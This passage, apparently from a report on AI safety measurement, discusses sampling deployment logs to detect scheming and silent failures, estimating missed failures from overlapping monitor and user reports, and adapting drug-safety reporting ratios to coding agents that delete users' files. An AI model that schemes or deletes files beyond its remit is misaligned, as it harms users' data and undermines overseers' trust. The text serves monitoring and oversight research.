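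Logs from real use record real tasks, and the total number of interactions is known. A developer that checks a random sample can find silent failures and estimate their rate, though its monitor can make mistakes. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring both developers' internal use and their customers' use, with protection for privacy. Normally only the developer can do this, so outsiders have to trust its sampling and its willingness to publish. METR also depended on developers' willingness to publish for most of its catalogue. Published cases don't show how often failures occur. OpenAI said its six reports from September shouldn't be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs across its models.

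A developer could use logs and user reports together to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose monitoring the logs finds 200 failures in a month, users report 50, and 20 are in both groups. Monitoring then caught 40% of the failures that users reported. If it also caught 40% of all failures, there were about 500 in total, and both methods missed about 270. The true number is probably higher, because monitoring and users are both more likely to catch obvious failures than subtle ones.

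### Missing denominators in aviation and medicine

Other fields have used incomplete reports for decades by separating the question of what can go wrong from the question of how often it does. In aviation, pilots and controllers report near misses so that investigators can find hazards before an accident, while safety agencies calculate accident rates from separate records of flights or hours flown. Drug regulators have a harder problem, because they often don't know how many people took a medicine or how many had a reaction and didn't report it. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from patients as well as doctors, and *Scheming in the wild* cites it as a precedent for learning from reports that nobody can fully verify.

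Drug-safety researchers partly get round the missing denominator by comparing shares of reports. Their proportional reporting ratio could be applied to coding agents as follows:

PRR = (a / A) / (b / B)

Here a is the number of reports about one agent that concern deleted files and A is the number of all reports about that agent, while b and B are the same counts for the other agents. If deletions made up 30 of 100 reports about one agent and 100 of 1,000 reports about the others, the ratio would be 3. The number of sessions cancels out, so an agent doesn't score higher just because it is popular. A high ratio gives investigators a reason to look closer, but a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the agent deletes files three times as often. An agent with few other faults can have a high ratio even if it rarely deletes anything, and a viral story about a lost folder may prompt the agent's users to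 report deletions they otherwise wouldn't have reported.
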